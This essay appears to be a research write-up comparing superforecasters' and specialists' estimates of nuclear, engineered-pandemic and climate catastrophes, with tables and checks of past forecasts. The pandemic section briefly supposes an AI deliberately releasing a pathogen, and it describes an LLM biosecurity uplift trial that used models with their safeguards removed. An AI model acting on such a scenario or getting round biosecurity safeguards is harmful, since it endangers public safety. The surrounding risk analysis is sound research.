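Participants also forecast whether events that could lead towards a nuclear war would happen by 2030, and said how each event would change their estimate for 2045. A detonation is "inadvertent" if a country's leaders wrongly believe they are under attack and fire back. It is "accidental" if safeguards fail and a weapon explodes without orders from leaders.

| Event by 2030 | Superforecasters | Specialists | Gap ratio |
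|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate nuclear attack | 0.5% | 1% | 2 |
| Inadvertent detonation | 0.1% | 1.3% | 13 |
| Accidental detonation | 0.05% | 1% | 20 |
| More than 500 deaths in a year in fighting between Russia and the USA | 1.8% | 5% | 2.8 |
| More than 500 deaths in a year in fighting between India and Pakistan | 6.5% | 20% | 3.1 |
| Chinese invasion of Taiwan | 19% | 25% | 1.3 |
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 30% | 25% | 0.8 |
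| Another new state acquires nuclear weapons | 5% | 1% | 0.2 |

The largest ratios are for accidents and false alarms, but the median participant in each group said that an accidental detonation would not change their overall estimate for 2045. Roughly 15% of participants would lower theirs, because the shock might push governments to act.

The last two rows are hard to explain if specialists exaggerate everything about nuclear weapons. Superforecasters thought the weapons were more likely to spread to new countries than specialists did. The Forecasting Research Institute had seen the same pattern in the tournament, where superforecasters expected more warheads and more nuclear powers, while specialists expected more use of the weapons. However, no more than three specialists answered the questions about the numbers of warheads and nuclear powers.

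Ideology doesn't obviously explain the gap either. Participants chose between statements on four disputed issues, including whether deterrence is fragile and whether complete disarmament is desirable. The two groups chose each statement in similar proportions, with no statistically significant differences. Among specialists, those at advocacy organisations tended to give higher forecasts and those in government lower ones. A selection effect would produce this pattern, but the differences may be due to chance.

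Williams and colleagues also tested for something close to own-field bias within the profession. Each specialist chose a regional rivalry to answer questions about. Assuming a nuclear catastrophe happened, all the specialists then divided 100% among its possible causes. Those who had chosen the Korean Peninsula gave it a median of 28%, compared with 20% from the other specialists. For Russia and NATO the figures were 25% and 20%, for China and the USA 15% and 10%, and for India and Pakistan 15% in both groups. Only the Korean difference was statistically significant.

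So people leaned slightly towards their own region, by a factor of 1.5 at most, and some of that may reflect knowledge rather than bias. But the test can't detect a bias that all the specialists share. The shares had to add up to 100%, so they would look the same even if every specialist had inflated the total risk of nuclear war tenfold.

In the tournament, the participants who best predicted other people's answers gave lower risk estimates. The 2024 survey's results were mixed. The specialists who were least accurate in predicting their colleagues' median estimate for 2045 (the bottom third) had a median estimate of 25%, compared with 2% for the most accurate third and 0.5% for the middle third. As in the tournament, people may have assumed that others agreed with them. But the specialists who best predicted their colleagues' answers about events before 2030 tended to give higher estimates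 of catastrophe.

### What the two groups thought policies would achieve

The second survey asked how much various policies would reduce the risk. Participants had to count only the policy's own effects. If two hostile governments signed a treaty, for example, the better relations that had made the treaty possible didn't count.

Both groups preferred the same two policies. One was a secure communications network connecting the leaders of all nuclear-armed states, which the median specialist thought would cut the risk by 25% and the median superforecaster by 15%. The other was for each nuclear-armed state to review its own systems for ways a launch could happen by mistake. Specialists expected this to cut the risk by 20%, and superforecasters by 10%. Specialists thought a package of six policies would cut the risk by 50%, and superforecasters by 42%.

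Although these percentages are similar, the groups start from such different levels of risk that they disagree widely about how much the policies would reduce it in absolute terms. The median reduction from the whole package was 2 percentage points for specialists and 0.3 for superforecasters. Both groups would give a government much the same advice on choosing among nuclear policies, but they would differ on how to divide money between nuclear war and other hazards.

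Specialists were also more hopeful than superforecasters that governments would act. They gave the communications network a 15% chance of adoption, or 25% if a non-profit received $500 million to promote it. Superforecasters gave 10% and 18%. More experienced specialists expected less from the policies than less experienced ones did, but their forecasts of catastrophe were no lower.

### From the first bomb to extinction

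Forecasters in the tournament also estimated the chance of a much smaller event, a nuclear weapon killing more than 1,000 people in a single attack by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters put it at 4% and nuclear specialists at 4.5%, about 1.1 times as high. Experts on other hazards gave 6% and generalist risk researchers 9%, so the nuclear specialists' estimate was the second lowest of the four. But their estimate for extinction by 2100 was about seven times the superforecasters'.

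If the two groups nearly agree on whether someone will use a nuclear weapon, they must disagree about what would happen next. A few bombs can kill thousands, but killing a tenth of humanity would take either a large attack on many cities or a severe nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and harvests fail. Extinction would also require the cold and hunger to reach people in the Southern Hemisphere and in remote places that nobody would bomb.

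Forecasters disagreed widely about nuclear winter. Some thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic one, while others doubted that a global nuclear war would. Nobody has been able to test the models. Their results depend on how many weapons explode, where and in which season, and on whether soot from volcanoes is a good guide to soot from bombed cities.

One team of forecasters wrote that most research on nuclear winter seems to come from people who have campaigned for arms control. The team added that it is hard to tell which way the causation runs. Campaigners may produce frightening models, or scientists who get frightening results may start to campaign. Knowing who has campaigned doesn't show which happened, so a sceptic would do better to check the models' assumptions about fires and soot.

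The evidence that they agree about first use is weak, however, because only four nuclear specialists answered the question about 1,000 deaths. Even the full range of their answers would have only an 87.5% chance of containing the median of their field. On another question, about which country would be first to use a nuclear weapon against a nuclear power or its ally by 2030, four or five specialists gave a median probability of 93.4% that none would, and the superforecasters gave 97.3%. The implied chances of use are about 6.6% and 2.7%, a ratio of 2.4, which is close to the ratio of 2 for a deliberate attack in the larger 2024 survey.

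The 2024 survey suggests that nuclear winter explains only part of the disagreement. A war can kill 10 million people through blast and fire alone, yet the groups' estimates for such a war differed fivefold. Learning that a deliberate attack would happen by 2030 would raise the median specialist's estimate for 2045 fourfold and the median superforecaster's 6.7 times. Multiplying the median estimates of 5% and 1% by these factors gives very roughly 20% and 7%. The groups would still differ about threefold after the first attack, mostly over whether a limited nuclear war would grow.

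The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) presents a pilot study designed around this distinction, in which skilled forecasters and specialists judged the risks of both nuclear use and the escalation that might follow.

### Forecasts that have come due

Nobody will know for decades how these forecasts turn out, but the deadlines for some older ones have passed. In late 2004 and early 2005, US senator Richard Lugar sent a questionnaire to 132 experts on national security and the spread of weapons, and 85 replied. Their median estimate of the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years was 20%, and their average was 29.2% (Lugar 2005, *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*), but no such attack took place.

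Lugar warned that his survey was not a scientific poll. He had chosen respondents whose opinions he valued, and he had co-written the law behind a large American programme to secure Soviet weapons. Almost four-fifths of the respondents thought their country spent too little on preventing the spread of weapons, and none thought it spent too much. *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024) found that most documents citing the survey took its numbers at face value despite his warning.

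The quiet decade is weak evidence that the numbers were too high. The chance of a decade without an attack was 70% if the true probability was 30%, roughly the survey's average, and 97% if it was 3%. The quiet decade therefore favours the lower figure by 0.97/0.70, or about 1.4 to 1. A reader who had thought the two equally plausible should now put 58% on the lower one. It would take ten such decades to favour the lower figure by more than 20 to 1. If 3% is compared with the survey's median of 20% instead, a single quiet decade favours it by only 1.2 to 1.

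The survey's median forecast of a nuclear attack within five years was 10%, so respondents thought it far more likely that none would happen. Yet in December 2009, with the five-year forecasts about to expire, Arms Control Wonk (2009) suggested that 2010 would have to be a terrible year for them to be valid.

Lugar's respondents made other forecasts that can be combined with this one. Their median ten-year probabilities were 20% for a major biological attack by terrorists, 15% for a chemical one and 40% for a radiological one, in which a "dirty bomb" contaminates part of a city. Booker and colleagues report that none of these attacks had happened by 2024. If the four risks were independent, the medians implied about a 33% chance that none would happen (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.85 × 0.6). Probabilities a tenth as high would have implied a 91% chance, so the outcome favours the lower forecasts by about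 2.8 to 1. The risks are not independent, as Lugar pointed out, and if they overlapped completely, the ratio would fall to 1.6 to 1.

The forecasts about new nuclear powers did worse. The median respondent expected four more countries to acquire nuclear weapons within ten years and six within twenty. Only North Korea, which carried out its first test in 2006, did so. If new nuclear powers appear independently and at a steady average rate (a Poisson process), an expected total of six gives a 1.7% chance of seeing one or none. The real chance is higher, because one country's bomb can prompt its neighbours to build their own, which makes both clusters and very low totals more likely. Even so, this is much stronger evidence of overrating than the absence of an attack. It can't show that specialists were worse than outsiders, because no outsiders answered Lugar's questions.

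Some specialists have given higher estimates than the survey's. In a 2007 discussion of terrorism, Richard Garwin, who helped design the hydrogen bomb, put the chance of a nuclear explosion in the next year at 20%, though he added that it could be 10%. Another specialist, writing at Arms Control Wonk (2007), objected that 20% a year compounds to nearly 90% over a decade, and thought the annual figure should be about ten times lower. No nuclear attack occurred in the next ten years. The chance of that was 11% if the annual risk was 20%, and 82% if it was 2%, so the outcome favours the critic's estimate by nearly 8 to 1. The critic had also written about terrorists building a bomb, yet the two specialists' estimates differed by more than those of the median specialist and the median superforecaster.

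Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist and one of Lugar's respondents, made the best-known forecast. In *How to Stop Nuclear Terror* (2004), he wrote that a nuclear terrorist attack on the United States was "more likely than not in the decade ahead" unless Washington changed course quickly. In an article for NDU Press (2018), he recalled betting $51 against colleagues' $49 that an act of nuclear terrorism would happen somewhere in the world before 31 December 2014. He lost, but the result favours a rival forecast of 5% by only about 1.9 to 1, because that forecast gave a 95% chance of no attack, while the break-even probability of Allison's bet implied a 49% chance.

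Allison argues in his defence that the warning may have helped to prevent the attack. His published forecast applied only if governments did "no more and no less than they are doing today", according to the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Attack Worst Case Reality*. Allison (2009) had made a similar argument in reply to John Mueller, a critic of nuclear alarm. Mueller treated President Kennedy's fear that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s as a typical alarmist error. Allison answered that Kennedy's warning had spurred the efforts that kept the number down.

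This can happen, but it makes a conditional forecast very hard to check, because any increase in government effort can be used to explain why the forecast failed. The bet is easier to judge because, as Allison describes it, he would lose if there was no attack, whatever governments did. Anyone offering those odds should already have allowed for the chance that the warnings would work.

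## Engineered pandemics: specialists and outsiders

The widest gap in the 2022 tournament was over extinction from engineered pathogens, which biorisk specialists rated about a hundred times more probable than superforecasters did. But the two groups gave fairly similar answers about laboratory accidents and biological attacks, which might lead to such a pandemic, and on some of these questions the superforecasters were more worried.

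### The routes to a pandemic

Williams gives the median forecasts for how many events of several kinds would happen by 2050. The forecasts need not be whole numbers, because the origin of an outbreak may never be known. If a panel of experts thinks there is a 30% chance that a pathogen escaped from a laboratory, the outbreak counts as 0.3 of an escape.

| Expected number by 2050 | Superforecasters | Specialists | Gap ratio |
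|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory escapes that kill more than 1,000 people | 0.68 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Biological attacks that kill more than 1,000 people | 2 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| Attacks by states that kill more than 100,000 people | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Attacks by other groups that kill more than 100,000 people | 0.038 | 0 | 0 |
| Countries that observers will believe have a biological weapons programme | 7 | 10.5 | 1.5 |

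Both groups expected attacks to be far more frequent than they have been in the past. Williams counts only one attack in the twentieth century that killed at least 1,000 people, Japan's use of biological weapons against China. At that rate, we would expect about 0.3 attacks in the 28 years to 2050. Superforecasters expected about seven times as many and specialists about twelve times as many, so the groups differed much less from each other than from the historical rate.

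The specialists also distinguished more sharply between countries. Participants forecast what share of an expert panel would agree that a given country had a weapons programme. For Russia, the median specialist said 95% and the median superforecaster 80%, but for the United States the median specialist said 8.5% and the median superforecaster 30%. People who exaggerated every biological threat would probably not have given a lower figure than the superforecasters for the United States.

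The specialists' answers are hard to reconcile with one another. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2023) reproduces more of the tournament's forecasts. The median specialist gave an 8% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity, about 80 million people, by 2050. That implies at least 0.08 expected events. But the specialists' median forecast for attacks killing even 100,000 people was zero, so the whole 8% would have to come from accidents or from something the questions left out. If it came from accidents, about one in six of the laboratory escapes they expected would have to kill 80 million people. The superforecasters gave 1.5% for the same outcome, which would require only about one in twelve of the large attacks they expected to kill that many.

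Williams suggests two explanations. People in one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for particular routes, or specialists may have been thinking of routes the questions did not cover, such as an AI deliberately releasing a pathogen.

The tournament's format made the first mistake easy to make, because most of the biological questions were optional and only a few specialists answered some of them. The people who forecast attacks may not have been the people who forecast extinction. The median can also be zero when a minority of specialists expect an attack. If four specialists expect no large attacks and three expect one each, the median is zero but the mean is 0.43.

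If the second explanation is right, the hundredfold gap is partly a disagreement about AI. Specialists who expected an AI to release a pathogen would give a high figure for engineered pandemics even if they shared the superforecasters' views on terrorists, governments and laboratory safety. The gap would then not be independent evidence that biologists overrate biological risk.

It is also possible that most of the answers are consistent, and that the groups disagree mainly about how bad the worst outbreaks could be. The gap ratio rises from 1.7 for attacks that kill 1,000 people to 3.8 for a catastrophe and 100 for extinction. Only the specialists' zeros don't fit this pattern.

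### Timing and the historical record

The groups also disagree about how much the danger will fall after 2050. Clancy converts the forecasts for engineered pathogens that kill more than 1% of humanity into yearly risks, leaving out futures in which AI transforms the economy or another hazard ends humanity first. The specialists' forecasts imply a risk of 0.41% a year between 2030 and 2050 and 0.13% a year for the rest of the century. The superforecasters' risk falls only from 0.06% to 0.05%. The specialists' figure is about 7 times the superforecasters' until 2050 and less than 3 times after that.

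A general tendency to inflate the hazard would not produce such a steep fall. Specialists may expect vaccines and other defences to catch up, which would fit Clancy's argument that science responds quickly to new threats. Or they may not have thought hard about how a forecast for 2100 should differ from one for 2050.

Of the biological questions, only the one about natural pathogens has a long historical record to check forecasts against. The tournament's teams most often estimated that outbreaks killing more than 1% of humanity within five years had historically begun at a rate of about 0.3% to 0.35% a year. Several teams noted that this would imply a 20% to 24% chance of another by 2100. The median specialist gave 8% and the median superforecaster less than 4%. Both groups had reason to go below the historical rate, since medicine has improved enormously, but the superforecasters went further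 below it and so have more to explain.

### The 2025 study of AI and epidemics

Most later research on biological forecasts concerns large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers worry that these models could give more people the practical knowledge to cause an epidemic. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028.

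This group of 46 specialists was much larger than the tournament's. The organisers recruited them from leading molecular biology laboratories, a professional research consortium, biosecurity think tanks and workshops on AI. Twenty-seven had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory research, and 78% of the group had a doctorate.

The median specialist put the risk at 0.3% for the year. Participants then estimated how the risk would change in 13 scenarios in which LLMs had acquired a particular ability. In one, a model matched the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures skill at working out why laboratory experiments failed. This raised the median specialist's estimate fivefold, to 1.5%. The institute describes the superforecasters' results as similar.

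There is therefore no gap here like the hundredfold one in 2022. The 2025 specialists even seem less worried than the tournament's superforecasters were. A risk of 0.3% a year from 2022 to 2050 would mean an expected total of about 0.08 epidemics on this scale, whether caused by accident or attack, while the 2022 superforecasters expected about 0.19 from attacks alone. But the 0.3% estimate is for 2028, and the risk may differ in other years. An epidemic that kills 100,000 people is also 8,000 times smaller than a catastrophe, so agreement about it may not extend to extinction.

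Both groups also thought safeguards would work. In a scenario where AI had given half of non-experts an advanced laboratory skill, the median specialist put the yearly risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies made their models' safety rules harder to evade and the law required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. Specialists who only wanted to raise the alarm would have little reason to be so optimistic about safeguards.

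### What happened next

Specialists and superforecasters both underestimated the speed of AI progress, so on this point the specialists were not alarmed enough. According to the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent expected no model to match the top virologists on the test until after 2030. But when the Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio ran the comparison, they found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

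Taken literally, the specialists' answers meant that the yearly risk was now 1.5%. A later survey suggests that few people drew that conclusion. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028. The median was again 0.3%, even though this question also counted outbreaks that killed fewer than 100,000 people but did at least $1 trillion in damage.

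The respondents were different people, and some may not have heard about the test result. Others may have decided after a model passed the test that passing mattered less than they would have guessed. If many did, the 1.5% partly resulted from asking people to imagine one striking development and then give a new estimate.

Parry and colleagues were mainly interested in a trial that measured laboratory skill directly. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt the kinds of laboratory tasks needed to produce a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and LLMs, some of which had their biosecurity safeguards removed. The forecasters predicted how many novices in each group would complete the three most important tasks.

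| | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters' median | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the novices' success rates was not statistically significant, so the trial found no sign that the models helped. Every group of forecasters had expected the models to help. The virologists were furthest off, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the superforecasters.

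This is one of the few cases where specialists and outsiders made forecasts related to a catastrophic hazard and then learned the answer, and the specialists had erred towards alarm. But much of the virologists' error had nothing to do with AI. They expected 30% of novices to succeed without AI, more than four times the real figure. People who have practised a skill for years may forget how hard it was to learn, which can raise their risk estimates even if they don't exaggerate the danger itself.

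The result is also noisy. Parry and colleagues compared each group's forecasts with everyone else's and found no statistically significant differences, though the order of the three groups held in more than 75% of the simulated samples they drew from the data. The trial used models from the summer of 2025, so it provides little evidence about how much newer models would help.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, the median started lower, at 0.18%, and fell to 0.10%. In this small group, better forecasters gave lower estimates of the risk, but the difference was less than twofold. Misjudging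 how novices would perform in a laboratory by 20 or 30 percentage points evidently does not explain a hundredfold gap between estimates of extinction risk.

### Disagreement within the field

A median can hide disagreement within a field. In the first survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the estimates for 2028 ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. That range includes superforecasters' estimates, but specialists who have tried to measure the threat also describe it as very uncertain. *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* (Boddie, Watson and colleagues, 2015), which surveyed bioweapons experts, called this type of assessment "fraught with uncertainty".

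Some practitioners are much less alarmed than headlines would suggest. For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience, who told her that biological weapons are very hard to make and that AI may not change this much in the near term. Her interviewees were not a random sample. The virologists in the trial survey overestimated what novices could do, so laboratory experience does not lead everyone to the same view of the risk.

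Others doubt the motives assumed in forecasts of mass-casualty attacks. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* lists among the field's "myths" the belief that terrorists want biological weapons to kill on a large scale. It also criticizes policymakers for treating the threat as imminent without much analysis of who the attackers would be. If few groups want such a weapon, making the science easier adds less to the risk than a biologist looking only at the science might suppose. However, a single group that wants one could be enough to cause a pandemic.

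### The case that published estimates are too high

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University and a prominent critic of high risk estimates, discusses several ways in which people overestimate existential risk in an interview on the podcast Bio(un)ethical (*#18 David Thorstad*). A sceptic can start by questioning the source of the estimates for engineered pandemics. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* uses an informal survey from a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk, where the median participant gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100. The participants had chosen to attend a conference on catastrophe, and nobody had tested their skill at estimating probabilities.

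The paper warns that such answers were probably "highly subjective and unreliable". It also uses earlier risk assessments and simple models, and calls all its results initial guesses. The sceptic could add that later estimates provide little independent support. The tournament's specialists gave 1% and Toby Ord about 3% for the broader outcome of existential catastrophe, but these figures come from overlapping groups of people.

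The best reply is that a poorly supported estimate may also be too low, and an estimate of 0.01% has no more data behind it than one of 2%. To show that specialists exaggerate the risk, a critic needs evidence that their errors tend to be overestimates.

Official forecasts provide a little evidence on whether the biological threat is overrated. In December 2008 a commission set up by the US Congress predicted that a terrorist attack with a weapon of mass destruction was "more likely than not" by the end of 2013, and considered a biological weapon more likely than a nuclear one. *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat* notes that the commission's report arguably did not substantiate this. No major attack had occurred by the deadline, but a forecast of slightly over 50% can easily fail by chance.

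Clancy tries to show that the errors lean towards alarm. He had to choose between the tournament's two groups to work out whether faster science is worth the risk of new biological weapons. The specialists' extinction estimates imply that speeding up science does more harm than good if humanity's future is worth more than about 100 to 500 years of present-day global welfare. The superforecasters' estimates raise that threshold to 20,000 to 100,000 years.

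Clancy trusts the superforecasters more, partly because the participants who best predicted other people's answers gave lower estimates. That argument has the weaknesses already described. His stronger evidence comes from forecasts about asteroids, volcanoes and other natural disasters. The third of participants most worried about AI gave a 0.14% chance of such a catastrophe by 2100, compared with 0.01% from the least worried third. AI has no obvious bearing on asteroids, so Clancy concludes that one side has a general bias. He thinks the specialists are more likely to be the biased side, because pessimists may be drawn to studying catastrophes, while he sees no reason why excessive optimists would do well in forecasting tournaments.

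One possible reason, however, is that tournament scoring barely penalizes underestimating rare risks. Someone who says 0.1% whenever the true chance is 1% will have a Brier score only about 0.00008 worse, on average, than someone who says 1%. A superforecaster could underestimate such risks for years without a noticeable effect on their scores.

Clancy's other evidence is a set of forecasts that can now be checked. For a 2014 report by Gary Ackerman, futurists and biosecurity experts estimated the chance that various groups would carry out biological attacks between 2013 and 2022. Clancy adds up the estimates and gets 1.23 expected attacks at the low end of the experts' ranges, 2.75 at the midpoint and 5.4 at the high end. There was apparently one attack. If attacks occur independently, exactly one is about twice as likely under the low figure as under the midpoint, and about 15 times as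 likely as under the high figure. This is strong evidence against the high figure but only weak evidence against the midpoint. No outsiders made forecasts for comparison.

Clancy thinks there is about a 3 in 4 chance that the superforecasters are right. A reader who agrees, and gives the remaining quarter to the specialists, should still estimate a much higher risk than the superforecasters do. Weighting the tournament's median extinction forecasts this way gives 0.75 × 0.01% + 0.25 × 1%, or about 0.26%, which is 26 times the superforecasters' figure. For the average to fall even to twice their figure, the reader would have to be about 99% sure that the specialists are wrong.

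## Climate change: specialists and outsiders

The 2022 tournament had no question about a climate catastrophe, so the evidence on climate specialists has to come from its warming forecasts and from other surveys of climate scientists and economists. Most of these cover warming or lost income, from which we can infer little about the chance that a tenth of humanity will die.

The definition of a catastrophe also fits climate change poorly. It requires more than 800 million deaths within five years, an average of 160 million a year. About 60 million people now die each year from all causes, so climate change would have to push the world's death rate to almost four times its present level for five years. A hazard that kills through decades of heat, hunger and displacement could do enormous harm without meeting that definition.

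### Expected warming

The median superforecaster in the tournament expected the world to be 2.6 °C warmer in 2100 than in 1850–1900, and the median specialist expected 2.55 °C. The specialists' forecast was slightly lower, but there were only nine of them, so the 0.05 °C difference is too small to be meaningful. Astral Codex Ten attributes the agreement to how much work scientists have put into modelling the climate, which leaves few surprises.

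Users of Metaculus, a forecasting site open to anyone, expected more warming than the specialists did. In November 2024, their median forecast was 2.95 °C on jzima's question *Global warming in 2100 over 1880 baseline*, and they gave about a one in four chance of 4 °C or more.

Forecasters who agree about the most likely warming can still disagree about the worst cases. Suppose two forecasters both expect 2.6 °C of warming, with normally distributed uncertainty, but one has a standard deviation of 0.6 °C and the other 0.9 °C. The first gives about a 0.1% chance of more than 4.4 °C, and the second gives 2.3%, roughly 17 times as much. If a climate catastrophe would require extreme warming, the two could disagree about its probability as widely as AI specialists and superforecasters disagree about AI risk.

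Larger surveys have covered authors for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. In 2021 the journal *Nature* contacted the 233 scientists who wrote the IPCC's latest report on the physical science. Ninety-two replied, and six in ten of those expected at least 3 °C of warming by 2100. In 2024 the *Guardian* contacted 843 lead authors and review editors from all branches of the IPCC's work. Of the 380 who replied, 77% expected at least 2.5 °C and 42% expected at least 3 °C.

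Climate Action Tracker, a research group that models the effect of national policies, put warming under current policies at about 2.7 °C in both years. The median answer to the *Guardian*, between 2.5 and 3 °C, is consistent with that projection. The median answer to *Nature* was at least 3 °C, which is at least 0.3 °C above the projection. Neither survey suggests exaggeration nearly as large as the gap ratios for AI or engineered pathogens.

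Fewer than half of the authors answered either survey, and the most worried may have been the most willing to reply. If every author who did not answer *Nature*'s survey expected less than 3 °C, the share expecting 3 °C or more would fall from 60% to 24%. That is the lowest the share could be, but it is unlikely to be that low, because busy people ignore surveys for many reasons.

It is also doubtful whether these authors are specialists in the question. How much the planet warms by 2100 depends on how much greenhouse gas people emit and how the climate responds. Katharine Hayhoe, a climate scientist at Texas Tech University, has written that emissions depend on people's decisions, and that "we are not experts in that". She added that climate scientists have little reason for optimism, having warned of the risks for decades. A forecast above the model's 2.7 °C may therefore reflect distrust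 of governments more than a view about how the climate responds.

Specialists have so far been too hopeful about the technologies that might limit emissions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares some of the tournament's forecasts for 2024 with what happened.

| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters | Specialists | Actual |
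|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Both groups expected more progress than there was, and the specialists were further off on both questions. People who exaggerated everything about the climate threat would be unlikely to expect its remedies to arrive early. But two questions are very little evidence, and the second makes almost no difference to the danger, because even 0.6 million tonnes would have been less than 0.002% of a year's global emissions.

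### Which discipline is the specialist?

Researchers find much larger disagreements when they ask what the warming would do. Nordhaus (1994), in *Expert opinion on climate change*, interviewed nineteen natural and social scientists about the economic cost of several scenarios, including 3 °C of warming by 2090. The natural scientists' estimates were 20 to 30 times as high as those of the mainstream economists. The sample included only a handful of people from each discipline, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but a difference this large is unlikely to be all noise.

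In the same nineteen interviews, the equivalent of a gap ratio is 20 to 30 if the natural scientists count as the specialists, far above any of the tournament's ratios for catastrophe by 2100. It is 0.03 to 0.05 if the economists do, which makes the specialists look complacent. A forecast of damage needs both the natural scientists' knowledge of how heat affects glaciers, crops and coral reefs and the economists' knowledge of how a country's income responds when one of its industries shrinks.

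Each side also has reason to think the other is missing something. An economist can say that farmers change crops, people move, and much of a modern economy operates indoors. A natural scientist can answer that economic estimates have typically assumed no tipping point before 2100. (A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a part of the climate system, such as an ice sheet, changes by itself and may not recover.) Earth scientists who reviewed the subject named the tipping of Arctic sea ice and the Greenland ice sheet as the greatest threats, and thought at least five other parts of the system might be close to a threshold.

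Some harm also never appears in economic output, such as the loss of a species that nobody trades. Roughgarden and Schneider, in *Climate Change Policy*, noted that researchers had paid little attention to such non-market damage. They also kept the outlying estimates in their own analysis, which can change the result a great deal when disciplines disagree this much. Suppose that fourteen of nineteen experts expect a loss of 2% and the other five expect 40%. The median is 2%, but the mean is 12%, and discarding the five as outliers would lower the mean to 2%. Roughgarden and Schneider report that earlier studies that allowed for uncertainty usually supported larger cuts in emissions.

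Robert Pindyck, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the usual computer models are poorly suited to estimating climate damage, so for *The social cost of carbon revisited* (2019) he surveyed economists and climate scientists instead. He asked how likely various economic outcomes were, including a loss of 20% or more of GDP, but not how climate change would cause them. From the answers he calculated a cost of $200 or more per tonne of carbon dioxide, with wide variation between experts. The figure fell to between $80 and $100 when he removed outliers and kept only the people who were very confident in their answers.

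That fall is weak evidence that the most alarming answers came from people who knew least. Pindyck trimmed the outliers and restricted the sample to confident respondents at the same time, so the trimming could explain some or all of the fall. People who give moderate answers may also feel surer of them without being more accurate. Even the lower range was well above the figures that the US government had taken from the models.

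Economists who publish on climate change do not seem complacent. The Institute for Policy Integrity, a think tank at New York University, surveyed everyone who had published on the subject in a leading economics journal since 1994. In 2015, 365 people completed the survey, according to Skeptical Science's *95% consensus of expert economists*. In a smaller 2009 version, 57% said the United States should cut its emissions whatever other countries did, and another 38% wanted cuts if many or all other countries promised them too. For a third survey, the Institute for Policy Integrity (2021) invited 2,169 economists, and 738 replied. They expected major losses of GDP and widely agreed that reaching net-zero emissions by mid-century was likely to be worth the cost.

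Economists' survey answers have moved closer to those of natural scientists since 1994. The change could come from new evidence, from differences in who was surveyed, or from both. The later surveys recruited economists who had published on climate change. Such economists are more likely to think it important than mainstream economists picked for their general standing, as in 1994. Only a third of those invited in 2021 replied, which may also have affected the results.

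None of these surveys measures the risk of a catastrophe, because the world could suffer economic losses on this scale and still be richer than it is now. If output per person grows by 2% a year for 75 years, it reaches about 4.4 times its present level. A 20% loss would leave it at 3.5 times the present level, and a 50% loss at 2.2 times. The average could hide famine in the poorest countries, because they produce only a small part of the world's output. But estimating how many people would die requires knowledge of famine, war and state collapse, which neither climate physics nor mainstream economics provides.

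### Estimates of extinction

Good Judgment, the company that supplied the tournament's superforecasters, asked superforecasters about extinction directly in a client project. *Superforecasting Long-Term Risks and Climate Change* (2022) gives their combined estimate of the chance that climate change will be a cause of human extinction: 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2300. They counted climate change as a cause if extinction would not have happened without it, even if something else killed people in the end, so a nuclear war over scarce water could qualify.

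The combined figures are much higher than most of the forecasters' own estimates. For 2100, one forecaster gave 10% and the rest gave between 0 and 1%, with a median of 0.00055%, or about 1 in 180,000. For 2300, 21 of the 26 forecasters gave 1% or less, with a median of 0.05%, four gave between 2% and 5%, and one gave 55%. In a simple average of the 26 answers, the 55% answer alone would add 2.1 percentage points.

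Ten climate and environmental specialists reviewed the early forecasts and suggested sources, but the published extinction estimates come only from the superforecasters. A gap ratio would need a matching figure from climate scientists, and it would depend heavily on which summary of the superforecasters' views it used. If climate scientists gave 0.1%, the figure that the generalist Toby Ord gives for existential catastrophe from climate change, their estimate would be a tenth of the combined estimate and about 180 times that of the typical low forecaster.

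One superforecaster showed how even generous assumptions could produce a small figure. They listed ways humanity might die out by 2100, gave each a probability, and guessed how often climate change would be a necessary condition.

| Cause of extinction | Chance by 2100 | Share that needs climate change | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 10% | 0.01% |
| Engineered pandemic | 0.1% | 10% | 0.01% |
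| AI | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nanotechnology | 0.1% | 10% | 0.01% |
| Natural disasters | 0.01% | 30% | 0.003% |
| Unknown causes | 0.1% | 5% | 0.005% |
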